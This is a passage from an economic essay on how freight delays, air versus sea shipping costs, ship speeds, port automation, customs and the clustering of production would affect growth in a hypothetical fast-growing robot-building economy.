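When ports are congested, goods take longer to arrive, so importers need to keep more on order even if their needs have not changed. If the delay rises from six weeks to 12, a factory that uses 100 actuators a week needs 1,200 on order instead of 600. If every importer spread these extra orders over six months, shipments would rise by 23 percent during that time. That would lengthen the queues again and give importers a reason to order even earlier.

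In real companies the effect is common but usually weaker than the formula suggests. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied 4,689 American public companies between 1974 and 2008. About two thirds bought more erratically than they sold, but the average amplification was only about 16 percent of demand variability. Their data were quarterly, which would hide swings that last a few weeks. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, found amplification in most American wholesale industries but not in retail or in most of manufacturing. Many manufacturers prepare for seasonal peaks by producing steadily all year, which makes their output less variable than their sales.

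The aftermath of the pandemic surge looks partly like a bullwhip effect. By July 2022, stocks at American retailers other than car dealers had grown by 18.2 percent, while sales had grown by 7.2 percent. The August edition of Flexport's *Freight Market Update* (2022) forecast that volumes from Asia to North America would decline for the rest of the year because of over-ordering and low demand. But retailers had run very low on stock in 2021, and their ratio of stocks to sales was still below its 2019 average, so some of the extra buying only refilled their shelves. The evidence of excess stock is stronger for producers of household durables, leisure products and capital goods, whose stocks had risen above their historical averages relative to sales.

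### Would shared data and AI planning remove the swings?

If every supplier could see how many robots the final customers were buying, none would mistake orders to refill the pipeline for a rise in final demand. Chen and colleagues calculated how much this would help. With five tiers, a six-week lead time at each and forecasts based on 12-week averages, the variance of orders at the far end of the chain is about 98 times that of final demand if each tier sees only its customer's orders, and 18.5 times if all five see final demand. Sharing the data removes most of the amplification in this example, but a lot remains because each tier still has to forecast over a long delay.

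AI planners might do much better than a 12-week average. In the formula, all of the amplification comes from buyers revising their estimate of average demand, which never changes. A planner that knew the average would reorder exactly what it used, and the bullwhip would disappear. In the experiments reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), human players who knew the pattern of demand still amplified it, partly because they lost track of goods they had already ordered, a mistake software should not make.

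Some historical evidence also supports the optimists. Bray and Mendelson found that the average bullwhip persisted but was a third smaller in 1995–2008, when many companies adopted electronic ordering and better inventory software, than in 1974–1994.

If a machine economy had a single owner, its planner would also decide how many factories to build, so it would know much of next year's demand in advance. This is the best case for AI planning, and it would remove most panic buying. Competing companies and countries would have less reason to share their plans. Even a single owner might redesign its robots every few months, while parts for the old model were still at sea.

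When demand really does shift, a good planner should change its orders by more than the shift, because it has to adjust everything in the pipeline at once. Suppose 90 percent of any departure from average demand carries over to the next week, and the planner knows this exactly. The variance of its orders is then 1.3 times the variance of demand with a one-week lead time, 5.4 times with a six-week lead time, and 10.6 times with a 12-week lead time. These swings are correct responses to new information. The planner could smooth them out by holding more stock, but that would tie up more machines and parts.

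## How much freight could move by air?

Air freight takes about a week from door to door, roughly a month less than sea freight. In an economy that grows at 0.7 per year, saving a month would justify flying anything worth more than about $52 per kilogram. Robots and chips are worth far more than that, while steel, transformers and most machine tools are worth less. With modest additions, today's air fleet could carry millions of robots a year, but not the contents of a whole economy's new factories.

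### A week instead of a month

A flight from Shanghai to Los Angeles takes about 12 hours, plus a few more if the plane refuels in Alaska. Shipments spend most of their transit time on the ground. Trucking the goods to the airport takes up to a day, screening them and loading them onto pallets takes another day or two, and the next flight with free space may leave a day or two after that. After landing, customs and collection take from a few hours to a few days, and then the goods must be trucked to their destination. The total is roughly three to ten days, and the pre-pandemic average from Asia to North America was 7.4 days. Compared with the middle estimates for sea freight, a week by air saves about 28 days to the United States and 43 to Europe.

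Air freight cost an average of $3.49 per kilogram worldwide in November 2026, 31 percent more than a year earlier, according to The STAT Trade Times' *WorldACD reports November air freight rate surge* (2026). The spot rate, which shippers without a long-term contract pay, was $4.06. Air freight from China to the United States costs more than average. Around November 2025, Air Freight News put the rate from China at about $6.50 to North America and $4.00 to Europe. If the North American rate has since risen as fast as the global spot rate, it is now about $9.

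Sea freight is priced by the container. On August 20, 2026, a 40-foot container cost $6,802 from Shanghai to Los Angeles and $4,401 from Shanghai to Rotterdam, according to the consultancy Drewry's figures in the Journal of Commerce's *By the Numbers* (2026). If the container holds 12 metric tons of machine parts, that is 57 cents per kilogram to Los Angeles and 37 cents to Rotterdam. Rates from China to the United States were still in the $6,000s and low $7,000s in November, according to Freight Right's *Freight Market Update & Analysis* (2026).

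The premium for air is therefore about $3 per kilogram on an average route and perhaps $6 to $9 from China to the United States. Airlines charge more per kilogram for bulky goods because they count each cubic meter as at least 167 kilograms. They bill a 90-kilogram crate that fills 0.9 cubic meters as 150 kilograms.

### What already flies

Aircraft carried 0.8 percent of international trade by weight in 2025 but a record 29.5 percent by value, according to *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Ships carried 87.1 percent by weight and 44.4 percent by value, so an average kilogram of air cargo was worth about 70 times as much as one of sea cargo. These figures come from 42 countries with 37 percent of world trade, and the global figures may differ somewhat.

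Few kinds of goods depend on aircraft. About 60 percent of traded products never or rarely travel by air, and aircraft carry more than half of the trade in only 11 percent. This group includes smartphones (77 percent by value), laptops (around 60 percent) and fresh-cut roses (around 82 percent). Roses are cheap for their weight, but they go by air because they would wilt at sea.

AI-related goods made up 53.5 percent of the value of air trade in 2025 but only 7 percent of its weight. IATA puts the share shipped by air at more than 99 percent for memory chips, 68 percent for data storage units and 56 percent for servers. AI hardware is a useful precedent for robots because buyers who want to expand quickly already pay to have it flown in.

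These shipments were still growing in 2026. *Air cargo tech shipments from Asia-Pacific to the USA* (Etim, 2026) reports that technology shipments by air from the Asia-Pacific region to the United States rose 15 percent. *AI需求激增重塑亞洲空運貨運市場 超越電商成主要成長引擎* (葉, 2026) reports that AI-related goods brought in nearly half of the cargo revenue of EVA Air, a Taiwanese airline. Its rival China Airlines attributed an 8.1 percent rise in cargo in the first half of the year to demand for AI-related goods, and AI and semiconductor freight filled Taipei's air hub in July.

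Chipmaking equipment also travels by air, much of it from Japan. It is delicate and expensive, and Cathay Pacific, a Hong Kong airline, uses software to plan how to load and secure it. The largest lithography machines weigh well over 100 tons, so ASML ships them in sections on several aircraft.

### What importers pay to save a day

A company's choice between a cheap ship and an expensive plane shows how much it values time. *Time as a Trade Barrier* (Hummels and Schaur, 2012) uses this choice to estimate the cost of a day in transit. Its data cover American imports from 1991 to 2005, including how much of each product arrived by air and by sea, what the freight cost, and how long the voyage took.

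In simplified form, their method fits this equation:

ln(air sales / sea sales) = constant − σ × ln(air price / sea price) + β × days at sea

Here σ measures how strongly buyers react to price, and β measures how strongly they react to an extra day of sailing. The value of a day is β/σ. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the price of the air-shipped version cuts its sales relative to the sea-shipped version by 3 percent, and an extra day at sea raises those relative sales by 3 percent. Buyers then treat a day's delay like a 1 percent price increase.

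Hummels and Schaur compared shipments to different American coasts, because a simple comparison between products could mislead. Exporters may fly their best goods and send the rest by sea. A ship from Rotterdam reaches New York much sooner than Long Beach, but flight times differ by only a few hours. If a German pump maker uses air freight more for California than for New York, quality is unlikely to be the reason, because the pumps are the same.

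They found that each day in transit cost as much as a tariff of 0.6 to 2.3 percent, though the published version of the paper lowered the top of the range to 2.1 percent. Trade in parts and components was the most sensitive to time. An earlier report, *Calculating Tariff Equivalents for Time in Trade* (Hummels, Minor and colleagues, 2007), used the same approach and estimated the value of a day at 2 percent for road vehicles, 0.9 percent for fruit and vegetables, and zero for crude oil, coal and fertilizer. At 0.9 percent a day, the average 18-day voyage to the United States costs a fruit importer as much as a 16.2 percent tariff.

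Later studies mostly used other methods but got similar results. Oberhofer, Pfaffermayr and Sellner (2018), in *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier*, compared trade among 63 countries between 2006 and 2012 and found that an extra day of border procedures was equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points. The time needed to prepare documents accounted for the effect. Their 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.002 to 1.64 points, so this result alone is weak evidence. They also review three other estimates:

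| Study | What it measured | Cost of a day, as a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Zaki | Time to export and import | 0.4–0.9 points |
| Carballo and colleagues | Border delays for Peruvian firms | 0.7–1.6 points |
| Freund and Rocha | Inland transport, mainly in Africa | 2 points |

Two biases affect all such comparisons. Countries that trade a lot can afford faster borders, which makes delay look more harmful than it is. Heavy trade also clogs ports, which makes delay look less harmful. Carballo and colleagues avoided both problems by using delays unrelated to the importer, such as those from random inspections and from other ships arriving on the same day. This made their estimate of the harm about ten times larger.

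### Why a day costs more than the interest

At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, tying up money in goods for a day costs 0.014 percent of their value. The range of 0.6 to 2.1 percent is about 45 to 150 times as much. Even in an economy that grows at 0.7 per year, where the capital could otherwise be growing at that rate, a day costs only 0.19 percent.

The rest of the cost comes from what can go wrong during the wait. Hummels and colleagues point out that goods can spoil or become obsolete. A phone, for example, can lose a lot of value during a long voyage. Uncertain demand adds to the cost, because a company that ships by sea must decide what to make weeks earlier and may guess wrong. Late parts can also stop a production line, which may explain why trade in parts is so sensitive to time.

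Waiting for a missing part can cost far more than the part's price suggests. If a $500 actuator is the last thing a $30,000 robot needs, each day's delay at a growth rate of 0.7 per year costs about $58, or more than 11 percent of the actuator's price. Flying in a replacement would be worthwhile at any ordinary freight rate. Companies already send predictable volumes by sea and use aircraft when demand is unexpectedly high. A robot factory could do the same and keep a smaller reserve of parts.

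It is unclear how many of these extra costs a machine economy would have. Good planning would remove much of the uncertainty about demand, but robots might become obsolete faster than today's machines. The break-even calculation below counts only the lost growth, so it probably understates the case for flying.

### The break-even price per kilogram

Suppose a machine is worth V per kilogram and flying gets it to work sooner by a time Δ. In an economy that grows at a rate g, the time saved is worth about g × Δ × V per kilogram. Flying pays if this exceeds the air premium P, so the break-even *value density*, or price per kilogram, is

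V = P / (g × Δ)

Saving 30 days (0.082 years) at a growth rate of 0.7 per year is worth about 5.8 percent of a machine's value. At a premium of $3 per kilogram, air freight is therefore worthwhile for machines worth more than $3 / 0.0575, or about $52 per kilogram. At the $6 premium that is plausible from China to the United States, the break-even value is $104. In today's economy, with interest of 5 percent, no other cost of delay and a $3 premium, it would be about $730, which is more than many laptops are worth per kilogram. Many laptops are shipped by air anyway, which is further evidence that importers care about more than interest.

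The prices in the table are rough, especially for machine tools, which vary greatly.

| Good | Price per kg | Value of 30 days per kg | Worth a $3 premium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | $0.80 | $0.05 | No |
| Large transformer | $20 | $1.15 | No |
| Ordinary machine tool | $30 | $1.70 | No |
| High-precision machine tool | $80 | $4.60 | Yes |
| $30,000 robot weighing 60 kg | $500 | $29 | Yes |
| AI server | $2,000 | $115 | Yes |
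| Finished chip wafer | $80,000 | $4,600 | Yes |

Flying the robot is still worth the cost after we allow for its packaging. In a 0.9-cubic-meter crate, it would cost about $520 to fly at the average rate and about $100 to send by sea. The extra $420 would save a month, which is worth $1,725. Flying would be worth the cost even at $9 per kilogram.

Adding the other costs of delay would lower the break-even value substantially. If each day of delay costs 0.6 percent of a good's value, 30 days cost 18 percent and the break-even falls to $17 per kilogram, so ordinary machine tools would go by air. At 2.1 percent a day, it falls below $5, which cannot be right for most cargo because the average kilogram in a container is worth about $6 and still goes by sea. The higher estimates probably describe a minority of urgent shipments.

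### How many freighters would it take?

Container ships carry about 1.9 billion tons of cargo a year, and aircraft carry roughly 70 million. Moving 1 percent of the container cargo to aircraft would add 19 million tons a year to air freight, and moving 10 percent would add 190 million.

The Boeing 777F, a large long-range freighter, can lift about 100 tons. Machine parts often fill the hold before they reach that weight, so we can assume 80 tons on the way out and 20 on the way back. A 9,000-kilometer flight takes about 10.5 hours. If the plane flies 14 hours a day, it makes about 240 round trips a year and carries about 24,000 tons, counting both directions.

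| Share of container cargo moved to air | Extra tons a year | 777 freighters needed | Jet fuel a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million | about 800 | 28 million tons |
| 10% | 190 million | about 8,000 | 280 million tons |

The world has roughly 2,400 freighters today, many of them much smaller than a 777. Assuming a 777 burns about 7 tons of fuel an hour, the 1 percent case would use nearly a tenth as much jet fuel as all the world's airlines now burn, and the 10 percent case would use almost as much as all of them. Jet fuel already cost 56.9 percent more in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to EngineerIT (2026).

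Ten percent is close to the largest share of container tonnage that could ever be profitable to send by air. If a tenth of the tonnage were worth at least $52 per kilogram, it would account for at least 86 percent of the value of all container trade, leaving at most 14 percent for the rest. A few percent is a more realistic upper limit for today's mix of goods, though the limit could be higher in a machine economy, which would ship more machines and less furniture.

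Existing aircraft could carry more freight. In 2025 they used an average of 45.7 percent of their weight capacity, according to IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis December 2025*. Raising that to 60 percent would add about 22 million tons, slightly more than the 1 percent case. But much of the empty space is on return flights to Asia or under the seats of passenger planes, rather than where shippers need it. Freighters carried nearly 58 percent of international air cargo in 2025, and the rest depended on passenger schedules. In July 2026, freighter traffic rose by 13.9 percent while cargo on passenger planes fell by 7.0 percent, partly because of disruption to passenger flights, according to IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis July 2026* (2026).

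Recent prices suggest that little of this spare capacity is easy to use. Worldwide tonnage grew only 2 percent in the year to November 2026, while average rates rose 31 percent, partly because of expensive fuel and the conflict in the Gulf. Airlines can move planes to the routes with the strongest demand. DHL's *Air Freight Market Update* (2026) reports that capacity between Asia and North America grew 11 percent in the year to late October, while the world total hardly changed. Machines could also take space now used by cheap parcels. Air cargo from China to Europe was already 18 percent lower in November than a year before, after the European Union ended its customs exemption for low-value imports.

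Building more freighters is slow. Boeing expects air cargo traffic to double in 20 years and the freighter fleet to reach 4,010 by 2045 (Etim 2026, *AI, semi-conductors and e-commerce traffic*). Airlines receive perhaps 50 new large freighters in a good year, so 800 would take 16 years. If Boeing and Airbus used all their wide-body assembly lines for freighters, they could make about 200 a year and build 800 in four years. New emissions limits also threaten production of the 777F from 2028. Boeing has asked for an exemption, but for no more than 35 aircraft (John 2026, *AI cargo boom to shift to ‘hyper replacement’*).

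These limits matter less for robots alone, because robots are light. About 600 crated robots fit in a 777F, so seven planes could deliver a million robots a year. Delivering 100 million a year would take about 700 planes. If output started at a million and doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in the seventh year. That leaves time to build the planes if someone orders them early.

### The price of a plane in a fast-growing economy

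Today's freight rates reflect today's cost of capital. In an economy that grows at 0.7 per year, a $200 million cargo plane would have to earn about $140 million a year to justify building it instead of more factories. Spread over 24,000 tons of cargo a year, that is almost $6 per kilogram. If fuel costs $1 per kilogram, it would add about $1.50 per kilogram of cargo, and handling and maintenance would bring the total to around $8. Ships would have to earn the same rate of return, but they cost so little relative to the cargo they carry that this would add only about 10 cents per kilogram.

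The air premium would then be about $7.30 per kilogram and the break-even value density about $127 per kilogram. High-precision machine tools, at $80 per kilogram, would go by sea again. The $30,000 robot would still go by air, at an extra cost of about $1,100 for a saving of $1,725. Robots might well build aircraft more cheaply, which would lower the threshold again, but the fuel cost would remain.

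Flying only the products of the last stages of production removes most of the freight delay. In the five-journey chain that adds most of its value late, the average dollar spends 71 days in freight. If the metal, magnets and motors still go by sea but the actuators and finished robots fly, with each air journey taking a week, the average falls to about 20 days. If the flights were free, this would cut the doubling time in Binder's model with instant construction from about 11.6 months to 10.8. At the higher freight costs, paying for the flights would cancel about half of that gain.

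This estimate is generous because it assumes all machinery is worth as much per kilogram as a robot. If factories consist mostly of presses, furnaces and ordinary machine tools, air freight would shorten the doubling time by less, perhaps by a week or so.

### Cargo that does not fit

The main cargo door of a 777F is about 3.7 meters wide and 3 meters high. A standard pallet holds up to about 7 tons, and heavier pieces need special supports to spread their weight across the floor. Most robots, motors and electronics fit easily, but many large machine tools fit only if the manufacturer takes them apart.

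The Antonov An-124, a Soviet-designed transport with a door over 6 meters wide, can carry about 120 tons. Only a couple of dozen have ever flown commercially, and regular production ended long ago. The largest power transformers weigh 200 to 400 tons, more than any aircraft now in service can lift. The frames of big presses and the shells of chemical reactors can be just as heavy.

Most robots run on lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire. Airlines are not allowed to carry loose batteries of this type as cargo on passenger planes, and on freighters the batteries must be mostly discharged. A manufacturer could ship batteries by sea in advance and fly the robots without them, as long as the factory at the other end keeps enough batteries in stock.

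## Could ships, ports and customs be made faster?

A container could probably get from a factory near Shanghai to a buyer near Los Angeles in about two weeks instead of five if every leg took the shortest time that some ship, port or customs office has already achieved. Only about a quarter of the time saved would come from faster sailing, and the rest would come from shorter waits in ports and on land.

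### What speed costs in fuel

Drag on a ship's hull grows roughly with the square of its speed. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so it grows with the cube. A faster ship also burns fuel for fewer hours, so the fuel for a whole voyage grows only with the square:

fuel per voyage ∝ v³ × (distance / v) = distance × v²

A ship sails the 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles in 17 days at 14 knots and in 10 days at 24 knots. At the higher speed it needs about five times the power and burns about three times the fuel over the voyage.

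Real ships depart from the cube law, especially at low speed. *Towards Improved Prediction of Ship Performance* (2022) found that a loaded tanker's power rose with speed by an exponent of about 1.8 at low speeds and 2.8 at higher ones. If a container ship followed the same pattern, with the change at 18 knots, it would burn only twice as much fuel on a crossing at 24 knots as at 14. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) compared the standard cube-law calculation with the fuel use that ships reported to the European Union. The calculation overstated container ships' consumption in 2021 by 13.9 percent. Three times the fuel is therefore toward the high end of what the faster crossing would use.

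### Fifty years of bets on fuel

The fastest cargo ships ever built were Sea-Land's eight SL-7 container ships, which entered service in 1972 and 1973. According to IMarEST's *America's remarkable record-breaking ships*, they cruised at 33 knots when 26 was typical, and needed 120,000 horsepower to carry about 2,200 TEU. An SL-7 could have crossed from Shanghai to Los Angeles in just over seven days.

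Oil prices rose steeply just as the ships arrived. By 1978 they generally sailed at no more than 25 knots, according to Sea History (1978), and went faster only to make up time after bad weather. By the square law, slowing to 25 knots would have saved more than 40 percent of the fuel, but the ships were still too expensive to run. In 1981 the US government bought six for $207 million, because the Navy wanted fast cargo ships and worried less about fuel.

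McLean then made the opposite bet at another company, United States Lines, ordering twelve large, slow ships because he expected oil to stay expensive. Oil prices collapsed as the ships were being delivered, and the company went bankrupt, according to Old Salt Blog's *A Look at McLean’s Clipper Ships*. Sea-Land later owned some of these 18-knot ships, and by 1997 it was looking for ways to modernize them because market demand was for at least 21 knots, according to ABB Review (1997).

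Maersk tried speed again with seven ships that could reach nearly 30 knots, intended to rush Chinese goods to the American east coast. *World's fastest container ships mothballed* (Wright 2010) reported that they burned almost as much fuel as ships carrying three times the cargo, and that Maersk had taken them out of service by 2010. *Fuel Consumption by Containership Size and Speed*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, reports that by 2011 more than half of the world's container capacity was "slow steaming" at 18 to 20 knots, although most of the ships could do about 24. Akers puts today's cruising speed at 14 to 19 knots.

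### The best speed when time is expensive

All of these ships worked, but whether they made money depended on the price of fuel relative to the value of saving time. Rapid growth would make saving time much more valuable.

Suppose that a ship burns fuel worth F per day at 14 knots, and that a day's delay to the ship and its cargo costs C. At speed v, the daily cost is F × (v/14)³ + C, and the number of days is proportional to 1/v. The total cost of the voyage is lowest at

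v = 14 × (C / 2F)^(1/3)

Ship & Bunker's *Maersk Q3 Bunker Consumption Down 6.3% Year on Year* (2026) reports that Maersk's fleet burned 5.81 kilograms of fuel per TEU of capacity per day in the third quarter of 2026, at an average price of $798 a ton. If we treat that as the consumption at 14 knots, the daily fuel cost, F, is about $4.60 per TEU. The ship costs about $12,000 per TEU, and six tons of average container cargo are worth about $36,000. At 5 percent interest, financing both costs $6.60 a day, and crew, upkeep and wear might add $2. The best speed is then just under 14 knots, close to how fast container ships sail now.

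In an economy that grows at 0.7 per year, the same day costs about $94 and the best speed rises to 30 knots. Because of the cube root, the best speed is fairly insensitive to prices. If fuel cost twice as much, it would still be 24 knots.

Raising ship speeds from 14 to 24 knots is more practical than aiming for 30 and captures most of the benefit. Ships now in service could not reach 30 knots, and drag at that speed rises faster than the cube law predicts. On the Shanghai–Los Angeles route, going from 14 to 24 knots would add about $150 per TEU in fuel costs but save time worth about $660. That is 2.5 cents extra per kilogram of cargo, compared with at least $3 extra for air freight. If a ship spends seven days in port per round trip, the higher speed would also let it make enough extra trips to carry about 50 percent more cargo a year without any new work for the shipyards, though ports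 would have to handle the extra cargo.

Some importers already pay more for faster shipping. Before March 2026, the American line Matson charged about $10,000 per 40-foot container from China on its fast ships, compared with about $4,000 on ordinary ships, according to a freight forwarder quoted in 第一财经's *2026年全球海上贸易可能零增长？* (2026). Matson's crossing from Shanghai to Long Beach takes about 11 days. The premium of about $6,000 was some 20 times the cost of the extra fuel, so customers were probably paying mainly for scarce space and quick unloading. For a container with 12 tons of cargo, the premium is 50 cents per kilogram. If the service saves ten days, that premium should be worth paying in a machine economy growing at 0.7 per year for anything worth more than $26 per kilogram, which includes many ordinary machine tools.

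### What automation has done for ports

Container ships spend about three quarters of their time in port at the berth, according to the World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2020 to 2024*. Ports can shorten that time by putting more cranes on each ship, or by moving more containers with each crane. A crane can lift two containers at once, or load an export container on the way back from unloading an import. Both methods need the yard to deliver the right containers in the right order, because they save no time if the cranes have to wait for trucks.

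Automated terminals have a mixed record on productivity. In 2021, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4 percent of the world's capacity. It found them generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis, however, associate the push toward automation with productivity about 30 percent above that of standard terminals.

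*Port Technology*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, is based on interviews with 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other groups. Two operators said their automated equipment was, unexpectedly, still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Some interviewees blamed rain and fog that blocked sensors, frequent maintenance, and unexpected events that needed a human. But one American operator spent ten years rebuilding its terminals as a single automated one, which doubled capacity and, by the operator's account, made the terminal the most productive in the country.

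The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal can hold more of them even if each one moves no faster. The World Bank considers consistency the greatest benefit, since machines don't tire and their handling times vary less. More capable robots might overcome the problems with fog and unexpected events, so the early results are weak evidence about ports in a fully automated economy.

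### Waits that faster cranes cannot shorten

Much of the time a container spends in port depends on schedules. If containers arrive at random, the average wait is three and a half days when a ship sails weekly and half a day when one sails daily. A large flow of machines could fill more sailings, so growth would shorten the wait, as long as the port had enough berths.

The yard on the import side has a similar problem. Some of the people GAO interviewed saw little point in opening terminals around the clock, because truckers did not want to come at all hours and warehouses were not always open to receive the containers. Driverless trucks and automated warehouses would remove both obstacles. Most of those interviewed said that simpler data systems, such as automated gates that identify trucks and containers, had already improved performance.

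Ships also wait to berth, taking about 11 hours on average from reaching the port area to tying up. The World Bank attributes this more to poor coordination than to lack of capacity. Under the proposed solution, *just-in-time arrival*, the port tells each ship when its berth will be free, so that the ship can slow down at sea instead of hurrying to anchor. This saves fuel, but the cargo reaches the berth earlier only if better planning also frees the berth sooner.

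Ports find it harder to plan when ships arrive in clusters. In Singapore, the share of ships that arrived off schedule rose from about 77 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2024, as ships avoided the Red Sea. S&P Global's *The Container Port Performance Index 2025* (2026) calls the resulting surges "burst congestion" and considers variability a greater problem than average speed in many ports. The five best performers of 2025, four of them in China, all had short and predictable ship visits for the amount of cargo handled, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Global container ports strain as performance index shows turnaround times rising*.

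### Customs before the ship arrives

Customs need not add any time to most shipments. With *pre-arrival processing*, the importer files the declaration while the goods are at sea, and officers decide which containers to inspect before the ship docks. Even a ten-day crossing leaves plenty of time for that. A *single window* lets the importer submit information once, on one website, instead of separately to every agency. *Port community systems* do something similar for shipping lines, terminals and truckers.

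UNCTAD gives before-and-after times for three countries that adopted such systems:

| Country | What the time covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Getting an import license | about 5 days | 3 hours |
| India | Ship's stay at a major port | 94 hours | 48 hours |
| Djibouti | Terminal operator's turnaround | 24 hours | 1 hour |

Morocco's result is the easiest to attribute to software, because the old procedure involved carrying paper between offices. India's improvement took ten years, during which its ports expanded cargo-handling capacity by 87 percent, so the new system probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In Djibouti, clearance itself became only four or five hours faster per consignment. UNCTAD also finds that countries with these systems score better on logistics, but cautions that the data cannot establish cause and effect.

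Trusted-trader schemes offer companies fewer inspections if they keep good records and secure their warehouses and trucks. Members tend to clear customs quickly, but well-organized companies would probably have cleared faster than average anyway. Such schemes would suit a machine economy, since the same few factories would ship the same parts every day.

Software can remove repeated data entry, lost papers and queues for a signature, but not delays that a government imposes on purpose. For example, the United States requires details of sea cargo 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, so that officers can stop a dangerous container from sailing. This adds little time if the container is waiting in the yard anyway, but it would limit how late a factory could decide what to ship. Physical inspections also take time, and some have to be random to deter smugglers.

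Export controls can take far longer. When China began requiring licenses for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them in April 2025, officials had up to 45 working days to decide on an application. That is about nine weeks, longer than the whole journey to Europe. AI could review the application in minutes, but a government that uses licenses as leverage has a reason to be slow. A general license covering a year of shipments would remove the wait, if the exporting country were willing to grant one.

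### By rail or road to Europe

Goods from China to Europe can also go overland. The land times and prices below are rough and change with fuel, borders and the season. The prices cover only the main journey.

| Mode | Days, door to door | Price per kg | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship via Suez | 36–64 | $0.37 | up to 24,000 TEU per ship |
| Train | 15–25 | about $0.75 | about 100 TEU per train |
| Truck | 12–20 | about $1.50 | 2 TEU per truck |
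| Aircraft | 3–10 | $4–5 | up to 100 tons per freighter |

A train saves about 30 days over a 50-day sea journey and costs an extra 38 cents per kilogram. At a growth rate of 0.7 per year, the time saved justifies the extra cost for goods worth more than about $7 per kilogram. For trucks, the threshold is about $17 per kilogram. Large transformers, at $20 per kilogram, and ordinary machine tools are above it, though the biggest transformers are too heavy for the road.

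Rail's main limitation is capacity. China–Europe trains carried around 2 million TEU in 2024, but many went no farther than Russia or Belarus, and ships carried roughly ten times as much between Asia and Europe. One of the largest container ships carries as much as 240 trains. The tracks in Kazakhstan, Russia and Belarus are also wider than those in China and most of Europe, so cranes have to move every container to another train twice. More terminals at the borders would speed this up.

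Political delays are harder to fix. Most freight trains between China and Europe cross Russia and Belarus, and when Poland closed its border with Belarus in September 2025, trains stopped there for almost two weeks. The route that avoids Russia needs a ferry across the Caspian Sea, which makes it slower and limits how much it can carry.

Automation might help trucks the most. A truck that averaged 70 kilometers per hour without stopping could cover the journey of about 11,000 kilometers in under seven days, but human drivers have to rest, and European law limits their hours. Driverless trucks could cut the trip to eight or nine days if border crossings were quick, although the fuel and the number of trucks needed would still make this expensive for heavy goods.

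### A best-case timetable

The table compares the ordinary times for each leg of a sea journey with the best that seem achievable on present evidence.

| Leg | To the US, ordinary | To the US, best | To Europe, ordinary | To Europe, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul to the port | 1–3 | 0.5 | 1–3 | 0.5 |
| Waiting in the export port, and loading | 3–6 | 1 | 3–6 | 1 |
| Sailing | 13–17 | 10 | 24–31 | 18 |
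| Stops at other ports on the way | 0–3 | 0 | 3–8 | 0 |
| Waiting for a berth, and unloading | 1–4 | 1 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Customs, and waiting in the import port | 3–7 | 1.4 | 3–10 | 1.4 |
| Haul to the buyer | 1–7 | 0.5 | 1–3 | 0.5 |
| **Days, door to door** | **22–47** | **about 14** | **36–64** | **about 22** |

The sailing times are based on a speed of 24 knots. At the SL-7's 33 knots, they would be about 7 and 13 days, but nobody has built a large modern container ship that fast. The day in the export port is possible because Shanghai and other Chinese ports let some containers go straight from the truck to the ship. The unloading time is based on ordinary ship visits in China, and the 1.4 days in the import port is the average for Gibraltar, the fastest place in the World Bank's data. Gibraltar is tiny, so India's average of 2.6 days might be a good result for a large port. The haul times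 are for factories that are both within a few hours of a port.

No port would achieve all of this while running close to capacity. But the Pacific timetable seems realistic, since Matson's crossing takes only about a day longer than the one in the table. Under the same assumptions, the actuator's trip from Korea to Savannah through the Panama Canal would take about 21 days instead of 40.

In the supply chain that adds most of its value late, the average dollar of value is shipped by sea about 1.6 times. If each journey took 14 to 22 days, the value-weighted delay would fall from 71 days to between 23 and 36. In Binder's model with instant construction, the doubling time would then be about 11 months, compared with 11.6 at today's freight speeds and 10.5 with no delay. The extra fuel would cost about 0.4 percent of the value of average cargo on the Pacific route.

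Faster ships would also make air freight less worthwhile. If the sea journey from Shanghai to Los Angeles took 14 days, flying would save only about a week. At the air premium of $7.30 per kilogram estimated for a fast-growing economy, flying would be worthwhile only for goods worth more than about $500 per kilogram. Chips and AI servers would still be sent by air, but the $30,000 robot would go by sea because its bulky crate makes it more expensive to fly.

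## How far could production be gathered in one place?

A large industrial region could probably make more than 90 percent of its own machinery, with parts travelling for a few days by road or rail instead of weeks by sea. In Binder's model, assuming instant construction, this would shorten the doubling time from 11.6 months to about 10.6, a slightly larger reduction than air freight could achieve. The remaining few percent would include advanced chips, precision bearings and special chemicals, most of which are light enough to fly in. It makes sense to build new factories close together, but moving existing ones would probably take more time than it saved.

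Production can be gathered at several scales. An *integrated site* has one owner, and parts move between its buildings in minutes or hours. A *cluster* is a group of many firms within about a day's drive of each other. A *self-sufficient region*, such as a large country, makes nearly everything it needs, but goods may take several days to cross it. *Closure* is the share of its parts and materials that a site or region can make itself.

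### From ore to car in 81 hours

Ford Motor Company built its River Rouge plant near Detroit between 1917 and 1928, and Henry Ford wanted it to turn raw materials into vehicles without a pause. In *Today and Tomorrow*, Ford (1926) put the production cycle at about 81 hours from the mine to a finished machine in a freight car, compared with the 14 days the company had once thought a record.

A boat took 48 hours to bring iron ore from Marquette, on Lake Superior, to the dock at Ford's Rouge plant. In Ford's example, the boat docked at 8 a.m. on a Monday, and the ore had become an engine casting by noon on Tuesday. The casting went through 58 operations in 55 minutes, and the engine was assembled, tested and ready by 3 p.m. A car containing it could reach a buyer in Detroit before 5 p.m., 33 hours after the boat docked. By 1940 this had fallen to about 28 hours, according to *Ford Rouge Railroad*,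 a page from The Henry Ford, the museum that now runs tours of the plant.

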